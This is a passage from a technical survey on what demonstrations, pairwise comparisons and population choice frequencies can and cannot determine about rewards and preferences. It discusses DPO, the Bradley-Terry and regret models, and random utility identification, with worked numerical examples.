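Villin and colleagues ask how to choose environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the friction or weight of an object, but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with a known bound on the weights, and that the expert's behaviour is noisy, with a known noise level.

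Their algorithm measures how informative an environment is by how much the expert's behaviour there would change if the weights changed. It begins by cycling through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the weights. After that, it always asks for a demonstration where it expects to learn most about the directions in which it is still uncertain. If there are n rounds with m demonstrations each, the loss in the worst of the available environments is, up to logarithmic factors, at most on the order of

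d⋆·d / (n·m).

Here d is the number of independent directions in the weights that at least one available environment can reveal, and d⋆ is a related quantity that also reflects how variable the expert's behaviour is. The number of environments doesn't appear in the bound, although it affects the length of the initial cycle. The bound applies only if this cycle takes up at most half of the rounds and m is not too large.

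For an environment outside the available set, the bound has an extra term that more data cannot reduce. This term grows with the permitted size of the weights and with how strongly good behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that none of the available environments reveal. If the lit corridors led to B in every building where Omar had walked, more demonstrations from those buildings would not help with the swapped building.

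In one experiment, Villin and colleagues generated ten environments that differed to varying degrees, each with 20 states and 5 actions, and collected 100 simulated demonstrations. They then tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments and recorded the worst loss. Choosing environments actively from the start gave a loss of 0.126, cycling through them gave 0.196, and learning from a single environment gave 0.244. Copying the expert's policy from a single environment gave 0.200, so the learned reward transferred worse than the copied policy. The same happened when the ten environments were evenly diverse (0.182 for the learned reward, 0.151 for the copied policy). For rewards learned from a single environment, both results contradict the usual claim that a reward transfers better than a policy.

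The version that skipped the initial cycle did better than the version covered by the theorem, which had a loss of 0.136. The cycle length the theorem requires depends on unknown quantities, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the budget. In a second experiment, with 100 random mazes, the version without the cycle needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it was indifferent between all the squares it could reach. The experts in both experiments followed the assumed model exactly. For experts who don't, the guarantees include an extra error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal.

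### Pooling data and fixing a baseline

Some problems involve many people in one environment. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) give the example of commuters who have to find new routes after a train line closes. Each commuter has used only part of the network, so their past journeys provide little evidence of how they value the rest. Tran and colleagues assume that everyone's behaviour mixes the same few patterns in different proportions. Specifically, they model the logarithms of a person's choice probabilities as a weighted sum of k shared functions, up to a constant in each state. Data from people who have visited a station can then inform estimates for someone who hasn't.

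The loss in a new environment provably shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of observed decisions. This requires, at a minimum, that the people who visit each state display all the shared patterns between them. In simulations with 128 people, the method inferred each person's rewards for states they had never visited. These correlated with the true rewards at 0.88 in a driving task, 0.53 in a navigation task and 0.78 in a recommender system. Learning each person's reward separately gave correlations of 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18.

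Pooling fills gaps in coverage, but it cannot remove the ambiguity from shaping, since everyone is in the same environment. Tran and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming they know the average reward in each state under some fixed mixture of actions. For Omar, the assumption might be that a dark corridor is worth 0 in either room, which rules out the shaped reward in the table. If he enjoyed the dark corridor from B, the assumption would be wrong, but his behaviour in one building could never contradict it, because some reward that satisfies the assumption would explain whatever he did. The reported correlations are between learned rewards and true rewards that both satisfy the assumption, so they don't test whether it holds.

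Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix a baseline in the same way and say they are not trying to resolve every ambiguity. They study how errors in the learned reward spread when someone uses it in a new environment. The obvious procedure is to learn the reward in the old environment and then plan with it in the new one. Hao and colleagues instead solve both problems together, which removes the leading effect of one source of error, an imperfect fit to the old environment's equations.

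They tested this in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions. With 2,500 episodes from the old environment, the joint method reduced the mean squared error in estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. Yet regret, the true reward lost by following the resulting policy, fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant that starts from the separately learned reward and then corrects it had the same regret of 0.168, although the error in its reward was 18.6, against 5.6 for the separate method. Hao and colleagues attribute the extra error to the baseline action, giving no treatment, because a mistake in its value affects every other reward. In this simulator, the error in the learned reward did not reliably indicate the quality of the policy.

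### Acting on all the rewards that fit

Without a second environment or a trustworthy baseline, one can still choose an action by considering every reward that fits the data. Suppose we know that the lake and the quarry are each worth between −3 and 5 to Ines. If the lake is worth x, the quarry is worth 2 − x, and the trip on the new route is worth 1.8 − 0.8x, which is between −2.2 and 4.2. Going might lose her 2.2 and staying might mean missing a gain of 4.2, so going has the smaller worst-case loss. Choosing at random, with about a 66% chance of going, reduces the worst-case expected loss to 1.44.

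Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose this worst-case rule for reward learning in general. They call the loss that remains under the best choice the data's uninformativeness for that use, and for Ines's bus it is 1.44. Skalse and colleagues' test only checks whether a data source guarantees the right result, whereas uninformativeness measures how bad the result could be. We can also use the rule to choose a reward, but the best compromise may not fit the data.

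The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in return that are consistent with the data, and outputs the midpoint. In a small example, a simulated person called Alice preferred one route along a road to another by 0.39. One demonstration and five comparisons left every value from −0.62 to 1.02 possible, so the algorithm estimated 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. For an arbitrary reward that fitted the data, the bound would have been 1.64. The range includes zero, so the data did not establish which route Alice preferred, and a single learned reward would not have shown this.

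Planning for the worst case can be too cautious, and the worst-case loss is infinite if the rewards have no bounds. The alternative is to minimise the average loss over the rewards that fit. Because the expected return is linear in the reward, this is the same as planning with the average reward. If every x between −3 and 5 is equally likely, the average trip is worth 1 and Ines should go. If we also know that she values the lake at 1 or more, the average falls to −0.6 and she should stay at home.

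The result therefore depends on how we weight the rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that even weighting all rewards within fixed bounds equally can favour some policies over others. Suppose Ines can go to the study, or to a landing that leads to the kitchen and the bedroom. If we draw a reward for each of the three rooms independently from the same range, and ignore discounting, the study is best a third of the time. Choosing the landing is therefore optimal twice as often as choosing the study, so equal weights amount to a guess, made before anyone has observed Ines, that she will probably choose the landing.

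Lazzati and Metelli instead choose weights that make every policy equally likely before any demonstrations are seen, and derive a formula for the resulting average reward. These weights favour no policy in the environment where the demonstrations take place, but they are still a convention, because the number of possible policies depends on how the engineer divides the world into states and actions.

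## Proofs about one person's comparisons

An observer who only watches Ines take the bus cannot tell how she feels about the quarry, but could ask her whether she prefers a trip that ends at the lake to one that ends at the quarry. Comparisons can cover outcomes that a person would never bring about herself, and they can show which of an action's possible outcomes she prefers. But they have ambiguities of their own, even if one person with stable preferences makes all of them.

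### One free constant per prompt

Developers of language models usually ask people to compare two replies to the same prompt. Suppose Ines's true scores are 2 and 1 for two replies to a question about cooking, and 5 and 3 for two replies to a question about tax. In the Bradley–Terry model, how often she prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 100 to both cooking scores doesn't change the predictions for such comparisons. Unlimited comparisons of this kind would determine the gap of 1 between the cooking replies and the gap of 2 between the tax replies, but not whether the better cooking reply scores above or below either tax reply.

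Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. With x for the prompt and y for the reply, the condition is

r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x) for some function f.

Equivalent rewards predict the same comparisons. They also lead to the same policy under the usual training objective, which rewards a model for high-scoring replies and penalises it for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. If α is the weight of the penalty, the best policy is

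π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding f(x) to every score multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/α), so the policy stays the same. For example, if the reference model gives the two cooking replies equal probability and α is 1, the trained model gives the better one about 73% of the time, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101.

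Direct preference optimisation uses this cancellation to train a language model without a separate reward model. Solving the equation above for the reward gives

r(x, y) = α · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + α · log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when we subtract the scores of two replies. A developer can therefore put the first term into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the language model itself to make people's answers as probable as possible. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each equivalence class has a policy that represents it in this way. The method selects the member of the class for which Z(x) is 1. That member gives the cooking replies scores of 0.38 and −0.62.

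A poor choice of constant can still make the training signal noisier in some algorithms, but the constant doesn't change the best policy. It also cancels when someone compares two models' average scores on the same prompts.

The constant matters when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to send every reply below a certain score to a human reviewer. Suppose one prompt has two excellent replies, each worth 10, and another has two dangerous ones, each worth −10. For each prompt, Ines would pick each reply half the time, and direct preference optimisation would give all four replies a score of 0. A separate reward model might score the dangerous replies lower, but only because of how the network generalises. Her comparisons are consistent with any constant for either prompt. To determine the constants, Ines would have to compare a reply to one prompt with a reply to the other,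 or rate replies against a common standard.

### Order and strength

Error-free comparisons reveal only an order, but mistakes that follow the logistic model also reveal the gaps between scores. Suppose Ines chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 95% of the time. Under the logistic model, the gaps are log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 and log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so B lies 88% of the way up from C to A. She should then prefer a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C to having B for certain. The inferred gaps can depend heavily on the assumed noise, but in this example normally distributed noise changes little, putting B at 87%.

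But suppose that one answer in ten is a random click and the rest follow the logistic model. Even an overwhelming preference would then produce the preferred answer only 95% of the time, because half of the random clicks go the other way. C could therefore be arbitrarily bad, in which case Ines should refuse the gamble. More answers about the same two pairs would not show which model is right. Her choices between A and C could help, since the logistic model alone predicts that she picks A 96.6% of the time, while random clicks would limit this to 95%, but detecting the difference would take several hundred answers.

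Developers rarely ask the same person about the same pair even twice, so they don't observe these frequencies. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, note that standard methods must instead infer preference strength from how the model generalises between comparisons. They propose using response times as extra evidence, because people tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. For Ines, the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B, and for Omar it is smaller. So even if neither made any errors, developers could tell them apart by the order of their response times.

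Response times also depend on the person and the difficulty of the text, so ResponseRank ranks them only within similar groups, such as one annotator's answers. In simulations, it matched a standard Bradley–Terry fit with 61–83% of the data. Shuffling the response times removed the benefit. However, the simulated people were designed to answer faster when their preferences were stronger, so these results don't show how reliably response times indicate preference strength in real people.

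### What comparisons of trajectories determine

Skalse and colleagues work out what an observer can learn about the reward in a Markov decision process from unlimited comparisons, assuming that the observer knows the discount factor and the noise level. They distinguish whole trajectories from fragments, which may contain many steps, one step or none.

| What the judge compares | What remains unknown about the reward |
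|---|---|
| Fragments, with logistic noise | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Whole trajectories, with logistic noise | Rewards for unreachable steps, and potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories, without errors | The same as in the row above, and the scale |
| Fragments, without errors | Rewards for impossible steps, the scale and, in some environments, much more |
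| Whole trajectories, without errors | At least as much as for lotteries |

Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward for each step, not just differences between rewards, because the judge can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If the noise level is 1 and Ines prefers a step to the empty fragment 73% of the time, the reward for that step is 1.

Whole trajectories have no such zero point. Potential shaping lowers a trajectory's return by the potential of its starting state, so if all starting states have the same potential, every return falls by the same amount and all comparisons stay the same. If we treat a prompt as a starting state and a reply as a single action that ends the episode, the free constant for each prompt, f(x), is the prompt's potential with the sign reversed. Skalse and colleagues let the judge compare trajectories from different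 starting states, which leaves only one constant free, whereas developers who compare replies only within a prompt leave one free for each prompt.

Error-free comparisons of fragments can reveal some strengths of preference because the judge compares sums of rewards. If Ines prefers a prize to two coins but three coins to the prize, then, ignoring discounting, the prize is worth between two and three coins to her. In some environments, enough comparisons like this determine the reward up to scale. In others, every comparison would stay the same under any change to the reward that preserves the order of the single-step rewards and leaves zero at zero.

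Comparisons with logistic noise and choices among lotteries therefore avoid the worst problem with reusing a reward learned from demonstrations. They determine how much Ines likes the lake and the quarry relative to staying at home, so an observer could tell whether she should still take the bus when the odds change. Potential shaping that depends on the successor state remains harmless in the new environment if the discount factor stays the same. But the comparisons contain no information about a destination that the old bus could never reach.

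### Clips judged by summed reward

In practice, people usually compare clips of equal length. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) require only that unlimited comparisons of such clips identify the optimal policies, which is easier than identifying the reward. They prove that if people compare clips by their summed reward, the comparisons can fail to identify the optimal policies in three situations.

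Even error-free answers can fail to show whether a bet is worth taking, as Ines's and Omar's rankings did. If a bet wins half the time and loses 10 otherwise, an agent should take it when winning is worth 11 but not when winning is worth 9. An error-free judge ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases.

This kind of failure can happen without chance. Suppose Omar can leave a building through a window, with a penalty of 10, or by walking down two flights of stairs. He should take the stairs if the penalty for each flight is 4, but the window if it is 6. In both cases, an error-free judge who sees only one-step clips would prefer a flight of stairs to the window.

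Knox and colleagues' next result applies even when the answers are noisy. Suppose Omar is walking towards an exit, and the task ends when he reaches it. One reward gives −1 for each step and another gives +1. Ignoring discounting, a three-step clip with no other rewards totals −3 under the first and +3 under the second. Both rewards therefore predict that a judge comparing two such clips is equally likely to choose either. If one clip also contains a coin worth 1, the totals become −2 against −3 under the first reward and 4 against 3 under the second, and both predict that the judge chooses the clip with the coin 73% of the time. The two rewards differ by 2 per step, but this difference cancels whenever the clips have the same length.

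Yet the two rewards favour opposite behaviour. Omar should leave by the shortest route if he gets −1 per step, but should never leave if he gets +1. If every episode had the same fixed length, the extra 2 per step would raise all returns equally and leave the best behaviour unchanged. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often force tasks to have a fixed length. In their own grid worlds, where episodes could end early, the summed-reward model performed extremely badly without a workaround.

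Comparing clips of different lengths would distinguish the two rewards. Under the first reward, a three-step clip is worth −3 and a five-step clip is worth −5, so a judge with logistic noise would choose the shorter clip 88% of the time, compared with 12% under the second reward. This is why Skalse and colleagues' theorem about fragments of any length doesn't conflict with Knox and colleagues' result.

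Comparisons of one-step clips also can't reveal the discount factor, because discounting affects only later steps. Suppose Omar can have 5 now or 10 in two steps' time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 8.1 now, so he should wait. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth only 2.5, so he should take the 5. One-step comparisons can show how much better 10 is than 5, but not whether 10 is worth the wait. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known applications to language models treat each reply as a single step.

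### Clips judged by regret

People may also care about what would happen after a clip ends. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't yet hit it, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher summed reward because only the second contains any damage, but most people would probably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues therefore propose that people compare clips by regret, meaning how much expected return the actions in the clip give up compared with the best available actions:

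regret of a clip = sum over its steps of (V(s) − Q(s, a)).

Here V and Q assume optimal behaviour afterwards. The probability of preferring one clip is a logistic function of how much lower its regret is than the other clip's. Suppose Omar loses 1 for each step and starts four steps from the exit. A clip of two steps towards the exit has no regret. A clip of two steps away leaves him six steps from the exit, so his best possible total falls from −4 to −8, and the regret is 4. The regret model predicts that a judge would prefer the first clip 98% of the time, whereas the summed-reward model predicts even odds. If he gained 1 for each step instead, neither clip would have any regret, because he could still stay inside forever. The regret model can therefore distinguish the two rewards.

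Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret always identify the set of optimal policies. A clip has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the optimal clips are the ones that no other clip beats more than half the time. Any learned reward that reproduces the judge's answers must rank the same clips highest, and so must have the same optimal actions. The proof works with or without noise, and even if the observer doesn't know the discount factor, but it assumes that the judge can recognise optimal behaviour.

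However, a reward with the right optimal policies may still be wrong in other ways. The regret of a single step is how far an action falls short of the best one, which is exactly what we can infer from how often a noisy demonstrator makes each mistake. So even with logistic noise, comparisons by regret leave potential shaping and redistribution over successor states undetermined. A judge who compares by regret would be indifferent between a bus trip that ends at the lake and one that ends at the quarry, since Ines made the same decision in both. The judge's answers would be enough to plan with the current odds of ending at each place, but not if those odds changed.

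Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues suggest in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that collecting comparisons by both summed reward and regret could provide more information than collecting either kind alone. For example, comparisons by summed reward show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while comparisons by regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

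### Which model people follow

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited online. The participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50 and most moves cost a dollar or two. They then compared short clips of the van's movements. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

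The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving people's actual answers typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither model predicted individual answers well. Rewards learned from large sets of the answers led to nearly optimal driving under both models. With small sets, the regret model led to nearly optimal driving more often. The comparison, if anything, favoured summed reward, because the researchers collected some of the pairs solely to help that model.

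Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later found the same pattern in four groups of 9 to 42 people whom they had not steered towards either model. An error-free version of the regret model predicted 7 to 15 percentage points more of the answers than summed reward did. In one group of ten, the regret model predicted 68.8% of the answers, while summed reward predicted 53.7%.

But people's answers also depended on instructions. Teaching another ten people to compare summed reward raised the summed-reward model's accuracy from 53.7% to 75.5%. In a separate experiment with nine people in each group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" raised the model's accuracy from 54.8% to 65.2%. The researchers had taught everyone the same reward, so an algorithm that assumed one fixed model could learn different rewards from these groups.

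Most of this evidence cannot show whether people judge decisions or their results. The change in expected return adds up the rewards in a clip and the change in the agent's prospects. In an environment without chance, it gives the same ranking as regret. With chance, the two differ. Someone who judges by the change in expected return prefers the trip to the lake, while someone who judges by regret is indifferent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested an environment with random tunnels on ten people without steering them. The change in expected return predicted 67.8% of their answers and regret predicted 65.9%, which is too close to settle the question.

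### Scores with a spread

A single score per reply also leaves out how much a judge's opinion varies. Ines might always find one reply fairly good, but find another brilliant on some days and useless on others. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study models that give each reply a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. They are mainly interested in disagreement between people, but the mathematics also applies to one person whose opinion varies. The probability of preferring the first reply is

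Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Adding the same constant to every mean doesn't change the predicted choices, and neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. For example, Ines should pick the first reply 92% of the time if the means are 3 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, or if the means are 6 and 2 and both standard deviations are 2. Comparisons among several replies might show that her opinion of one varies twice as much as her opinion of another, but not whether the standard deviations are 1 and 2 or 10 and 20. If she compares replies only within each prompt, both the constant and the scale can differ from prompt to prompt.

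Fang and colleagues prove that two questions about each reply on its own resolve this. Choose two fixed thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂, which might stand for "acceptable" and "excellent", and find out how often the judge rates the reply above each one. If these frequencies are q₁ and q₂, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)) and r = τ₁ + s · Φ⁻¹(q₁).

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and Ines finds a reply at least acceptable 84% of the time and excellent 16% of the time. Its mean is then 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If she finds another reply at least acceptable 69% of the time and excellent 31% of the time, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. She would choose each reply over the other half the time, but she would find the second unacceptable about twice as often as the first.

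Using the same thresholds for every prompt also removes the free constant and scale for each prompt. This requires Ines to mean the same thing by "acceptable" whether she is reading about cooking or tax. It also requires the distributions to be normal, which the two frequencies alone cannot disprove, because some normal distribution fits any pair with q₁ greater than q₂.

In simulations, the method recovered both the means and the standard deviations. Existing comparison datasets mostly lack ratings of individual replies, so for real data Fang and colleagues obtained the labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. They set the thresholds at two quantiles of these scores. The thresholds therefore depend on the other model's scale, which may not match that of the people who made the comparisons. If that model learned only from comparisons within prompts, its data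 didn't determine its constant for each prompt either, and those constants would carry over to the new reward model.

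## Proofs about choice frequencies in a population

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people, and the pooled data may record only how often people chose each option. These frequencies don't show which choices came from the same person. Two populations can therefore produce identical frequencies even if no one in the first population ranks the options the same way as anyone in the second.

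### Four replies and two populations

Peter Fishburn published an example in 1998 that needs only four options, and Turansick (2021) restates it in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*. Let the options be four replies to a question:

- a is short and cites sources.
- b is long and cites sources.
- c is short and cites none.
- d is long and cites none.

Everyone wants sources, so everyone ranks a and b above c and d. People disagree only about length, and they can do so in two ways.

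| | Half of the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Matched population | a, b, c, d | b, a, d, c |
| Crossed population | a, b, d, c | b, a, c, d |

In the matched population, half of the people always prefer the shorter reply and half always prefer the longer one. In the crossed population, half prefer the shorter reply when the replies cite sources and the longer one when they don't. The other half have the reverse preferences, perhaps because they don't want to read long replies full of claims they can't check.

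There are eleven menus of two or more replies. Four include both a and b, and from each of these half of the people choose a and half choose b. Six include only one of a and b, and everyone chooses it. The last menu contains only c and d, and half of the people choose each. These marginal frequencies are the same in both populations, which differ only in how preferences occur together, so even unlimited data on choice frequencies cannot distinguish them.

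Suppose an assistant learns that Ines prefers a to b, and then must answer a question that has no sources. In the matched population she wants the short reply, and in the crossed population she wants the long one. Her choice between a and b perfectly predicts which reply she wants in both populations, but in opposite directions. A developer who took her choice to mean that she likes short replies, and interpreted everyone else's choices the same way, would be right about everyone in the matched population and wrong about everyone in the crossed one. Guessing would be right half the time, so in the crossed population this kind of personalisation is worse than none.

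The ambiguity is harmless if the developer must give everyone the same reply, because half the people in either population will get the length they prefer, whichever the developer picks.

### What the frequencies determine

With three options or fewer, choice frequencies determine the whole population. For options x, y and z,

share who rank x first, y second and z last = P(y from {y, z}) − P(y from {x, y, z}).

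Anyone who chooses y from x, y and z would also choose it from y and z. The people who choose y only when x is removed are exactly those who rank x first and y second. For example, if 60% choose y over z and 35% choose y from all three, then 25% rank them in the order x, y, z.

With four options, similar sums and differences give the share of people who rank exactly a and b above c, but they don't show whether those people prefer a or b. Turansick notes that in general, for each option and each set of other options, the frequencies determine only what share of people rank exactly that set above the option.

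Counting also shows that choice frequencies cannot, in general, determine what share of a population holds each ranking. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, so 23 shares can vary freely, but the eleven menus provide only 17 independent frequencies. With ten options, there are more than 3.6 million free shares and only 4,097 independent frequencies.

Turansick pictures each ranking as a route that starts with all the options and removes the favourite at each step until none are left. The frequencies show what share of people travel along each stretch. In Fishburn's example, everyone reaches the point where only c and d remain, half by removing a and then b, and half by removing b and then a. From there, half remove c first and half remove d first. The frequencies don't show how many of the people who removed a before b also remove c before d.

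Turansick proves that choice frequencies determine the population unless two of the rankings people hold agree on which options are at the top but order both the top options and the remaining ones differently. So if every possible ranking of four or more options occurs in a population, its choice frequencies never determine it. Turansick also proves that the frequencies determine which rankings occur only when they also determine how common each one is.

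### Swapping the ends of rankings

Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, describe all the populations that share the same choice frequencies, using swaps between rankings. Each swap takes two rankings with the same set of k best options, cuts both after position k, and exchanges the lower parts. For example, cutting a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c after the second position gives a, b, d, c and b, a, c, d, which changes the matched population into the crossed one.

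If equal numbers of people hold the two original rankings, and all of them change to the two new ones, every choice frequency stays the same. The change affects only which upper part of a ranking goes with which lower part, so the population keeps the same upper parts and the same lower parts. People's choices from a menu depend only on the upper parts if the menu includes at least one of the k best options, and only on the lower parts otherwise.

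The harder half of the theorem is that whenever two populations produce the same frequencies on every menu, a finite sequence of such swaps turns one into the other, although some swaps may involve only part of each group. An earlier version of the work, Caradonna and Turansick's *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* (2024), gives an example with six options where one swap isn't enough. One population is split equally among the rankings abcdef, baefcd and cdbafe, and the other among abefcd, bacdfe and cdbaef. Exchanging the last four options of the first two rankings gives abefcd and bacdef. The ranking bacdef has the same top four options as cdbafe, in a different order, and exchanging the last two options of these rankings gives bacdfe and cdbaef.

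The swaps also show how large the uncertainty is. Caradonna and Turansick imagine voters who rank regional rail (a), local buses and subways (b), congestion pricing (c) and bike lanes (d). Suppose the data fit a population with these shares:

| Ranking | Share in one population that fits | Share after moving t |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 1/4 | 1/4 − t |
| b, a, d, c | 1/4 | 1/4 − t |
| a, b, d, c (suburban commuters) | 3/8 | 3/8 + t |
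| b, a, c, d | 1/8 | 1/8 + t |

No share can be negative, so t must lie between −1/8 and 1/4. Suburban commuters could therefore make up anywhere from 1/4 to 5/8 of the voters. Even with polls on every menu, a city could not tell whether a policy that helped only this group would help a minority or a majority of voters.

### Several answers from the same person

The simplest remedy is to ask each person both questions about length. In the matched population, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers c to d, while in the crossed population none of them do. Asking a few people would be enough to tell the populations apart, provided the developer records who gave which answers.

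This does reveal more about each person than the developer may need. In *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, Kumar (2026) studies what a planner can learn from one person's choices without learning anything else. One requirement is that any two rankings the planner wants to treat alike can be connected by swapping neighbouring options one pair at a time, with every ranking along the way in the same group. "Ines's tastes in length are matched" fails this requirement. Getting from preferring both short replies to preferring both long ones means reversing one preference before the other, and in between her tastes are crossed. So no set of menus can reveal whether her tastes are matched without also revealing what they are.

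A single choice can reveal a person's preferred length both with and without sources if the options are gambles. For example, a researcher could tell people that a coin toss will decide whether their reply cites sources, and ask them to choose a length for each case in advance. Anyone who maximises expected utility picks the length they prefer in each case. People in the matched population then choose "short, short" or "long, long", and people in the crossed population choose one of the mixed plans. Turansick reports that Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) proved more generally that choice frequencies among lotteries determine the population if everyone maximises expected utility. However, Lin (2020) showed that even slightly weakening the independence axiom removes this guarantee.

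Linking each person's answers also helps when people make mistakes. Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, assume that a population consists of a few types, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores, and that every person answers several comparisons. Their algorithm counts how often pairs and triples of answers occur in the same person, uses these counts to separate the types, and then estimates each type's scores. If we code a choice of the shorter reply as +1 and the longer as −1, the product of a person's answers to the two length questions averages +1 in the matched population and −1 in the crossed one, while the answers to each question average 0 in both.

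The guarantee requires the types to be few and sufficiently different. With n options, the number of types must be far below n^(2/7), which is about 7 for a thousand options. The number of people needed grows roughly as n³.

### One choice among three replies

Asking the same person many questions is expensive, so it would be useful if one answer from each person were enough. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study this case for people who make logistic mistakes. They assume that each person scores a reply by a weighted sum of its features, β·ψ, where ψ lists the features and β lists that person's weights. They want to find out how β varies across the population.

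One comparison from each person isn't enough to identify a population's preferences, even with infinitely many people. Suppose half of them have weights β and the other half have the opposite weights −β. If people in one half prefer a reply 88% of the time, people in the other half prefer it 12% of the time, and the average is 50%. The average is 50% for every pair of replies and every β, so the data would be the same whether the population had two groups with strong, opposite preferences or no preferences at all.

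Choices among three replies can distinguish a population that is indifferent to length from one split between opposite preferences. Suppose the replies differ only in length, scored 1 for short, 0 for medium and −1 for long. If everyone's weight on length is 0, each reply gets a third of the choices. If half of the people have a weight of 2 and half have −2, only about 12% choose the medium reply, because each person favours either the short or the long one. With weights of 1 and −1, about 24% choose it.

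We can see what the third option adds by expanding the choice probabilities for small differences between replies. If two replies differ by d in their only feature, the probability of choosing the one with more of it is

1/2 + E[β]·d/4 − E[β³]·d³/48 + …

The even powers of β are missing, so comparisons contain no information about E[β²], which measures how far people's weights spread around zero. With three replies at −d, 0 and d, the probability of choosing the middle one is

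1/3 − E[β²]·d²/9 + …

and the spread becomes visible.

Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem by Fox and colleagues (2012) that choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of β under three further conditions. The features must vary continuously over a range that includes zero for every option. People's weights must be independent of the replies they see. The averages of the powers of β must be finite and grow slowly enough that together they determine the distribution.

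This seems to contradict Oh and Shah, who use Fishburn's four rankings to show that three-way comparisons can fail to distinguish populations. If any one of the four replies is removed, the matched and crossed populations rank the other three in the same ways, equally often, so even complete rankings of three replies would not distinguish them. Oh and Shah also cite a more general result that some mixtures of up to n/2 types over n options look the same in all comparisons of about log n options at a time.

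Fishburn's example has a fixed list of four options, whereas the theorem assumes the developer can vary the features and build new replies. For example, the developer could write replies in two parts, only one of which cites sources, and make both parts short, both medium or both long. Suppose a part adds 1 to a person's score if it has the length they like, subtracts 1 if it has the opposite length, and adds nothing if it is medium. In the matched population, each person gives either the short or the long reply a score of 2 and the other −2, so about 12% choose the medium reply. In the crossed population, each person likes one part of the short reply and dislikes its other part, and the same is true of the long reply, so all three replies score 0 and a third of the people choose the medium one.

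This works because the weighted sum ties people's opinions of new replies to their opinions of the old ones. If people judged a two-part reply as a whole, for instance because they preferred both parts to have the same style, their choices might show nothing about the original four.

The results also differ in how they treat mistakes. People in Fishburn's example never make any, which a logistic model could represent only with infinitely large weights, and the theorem excludes those. With finite weights, choice frequencies can distinguish the populations even with the original replies. Suppose sources add 3 to a score, and length adds or subtracts 1. In the matched population, a person who likes long replies scores a at 2 and d at 1, so she chooses d over a 27% of the time. A person who likes short replies scores them at 4 and −1, and almost never chooses d. The average is 14%. In the crossed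 population, the gap is 3 for everyone, so they choose d about 5% of the time. The frequencies differ only because of mistakes, so this evidence again depends on the assumed noise.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated people, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person chose once, either between two phrases or among three. An algorithm then sorted the people into types and trained a language model for each type.

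| Accuracy of the trained models | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| True personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the opposite personalities, as the theory suggests, but accuracy was still far below what the algorithm could reach with known personalities. For the third personality, pairs did slightly better than three-way choices, and a single model for everyone did better still. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of identification, because a choice among three phrases contains more information than a choice between two. The theorem requires features that vary continuously, but the phrases had trait scores of only −1, 0 or 1.

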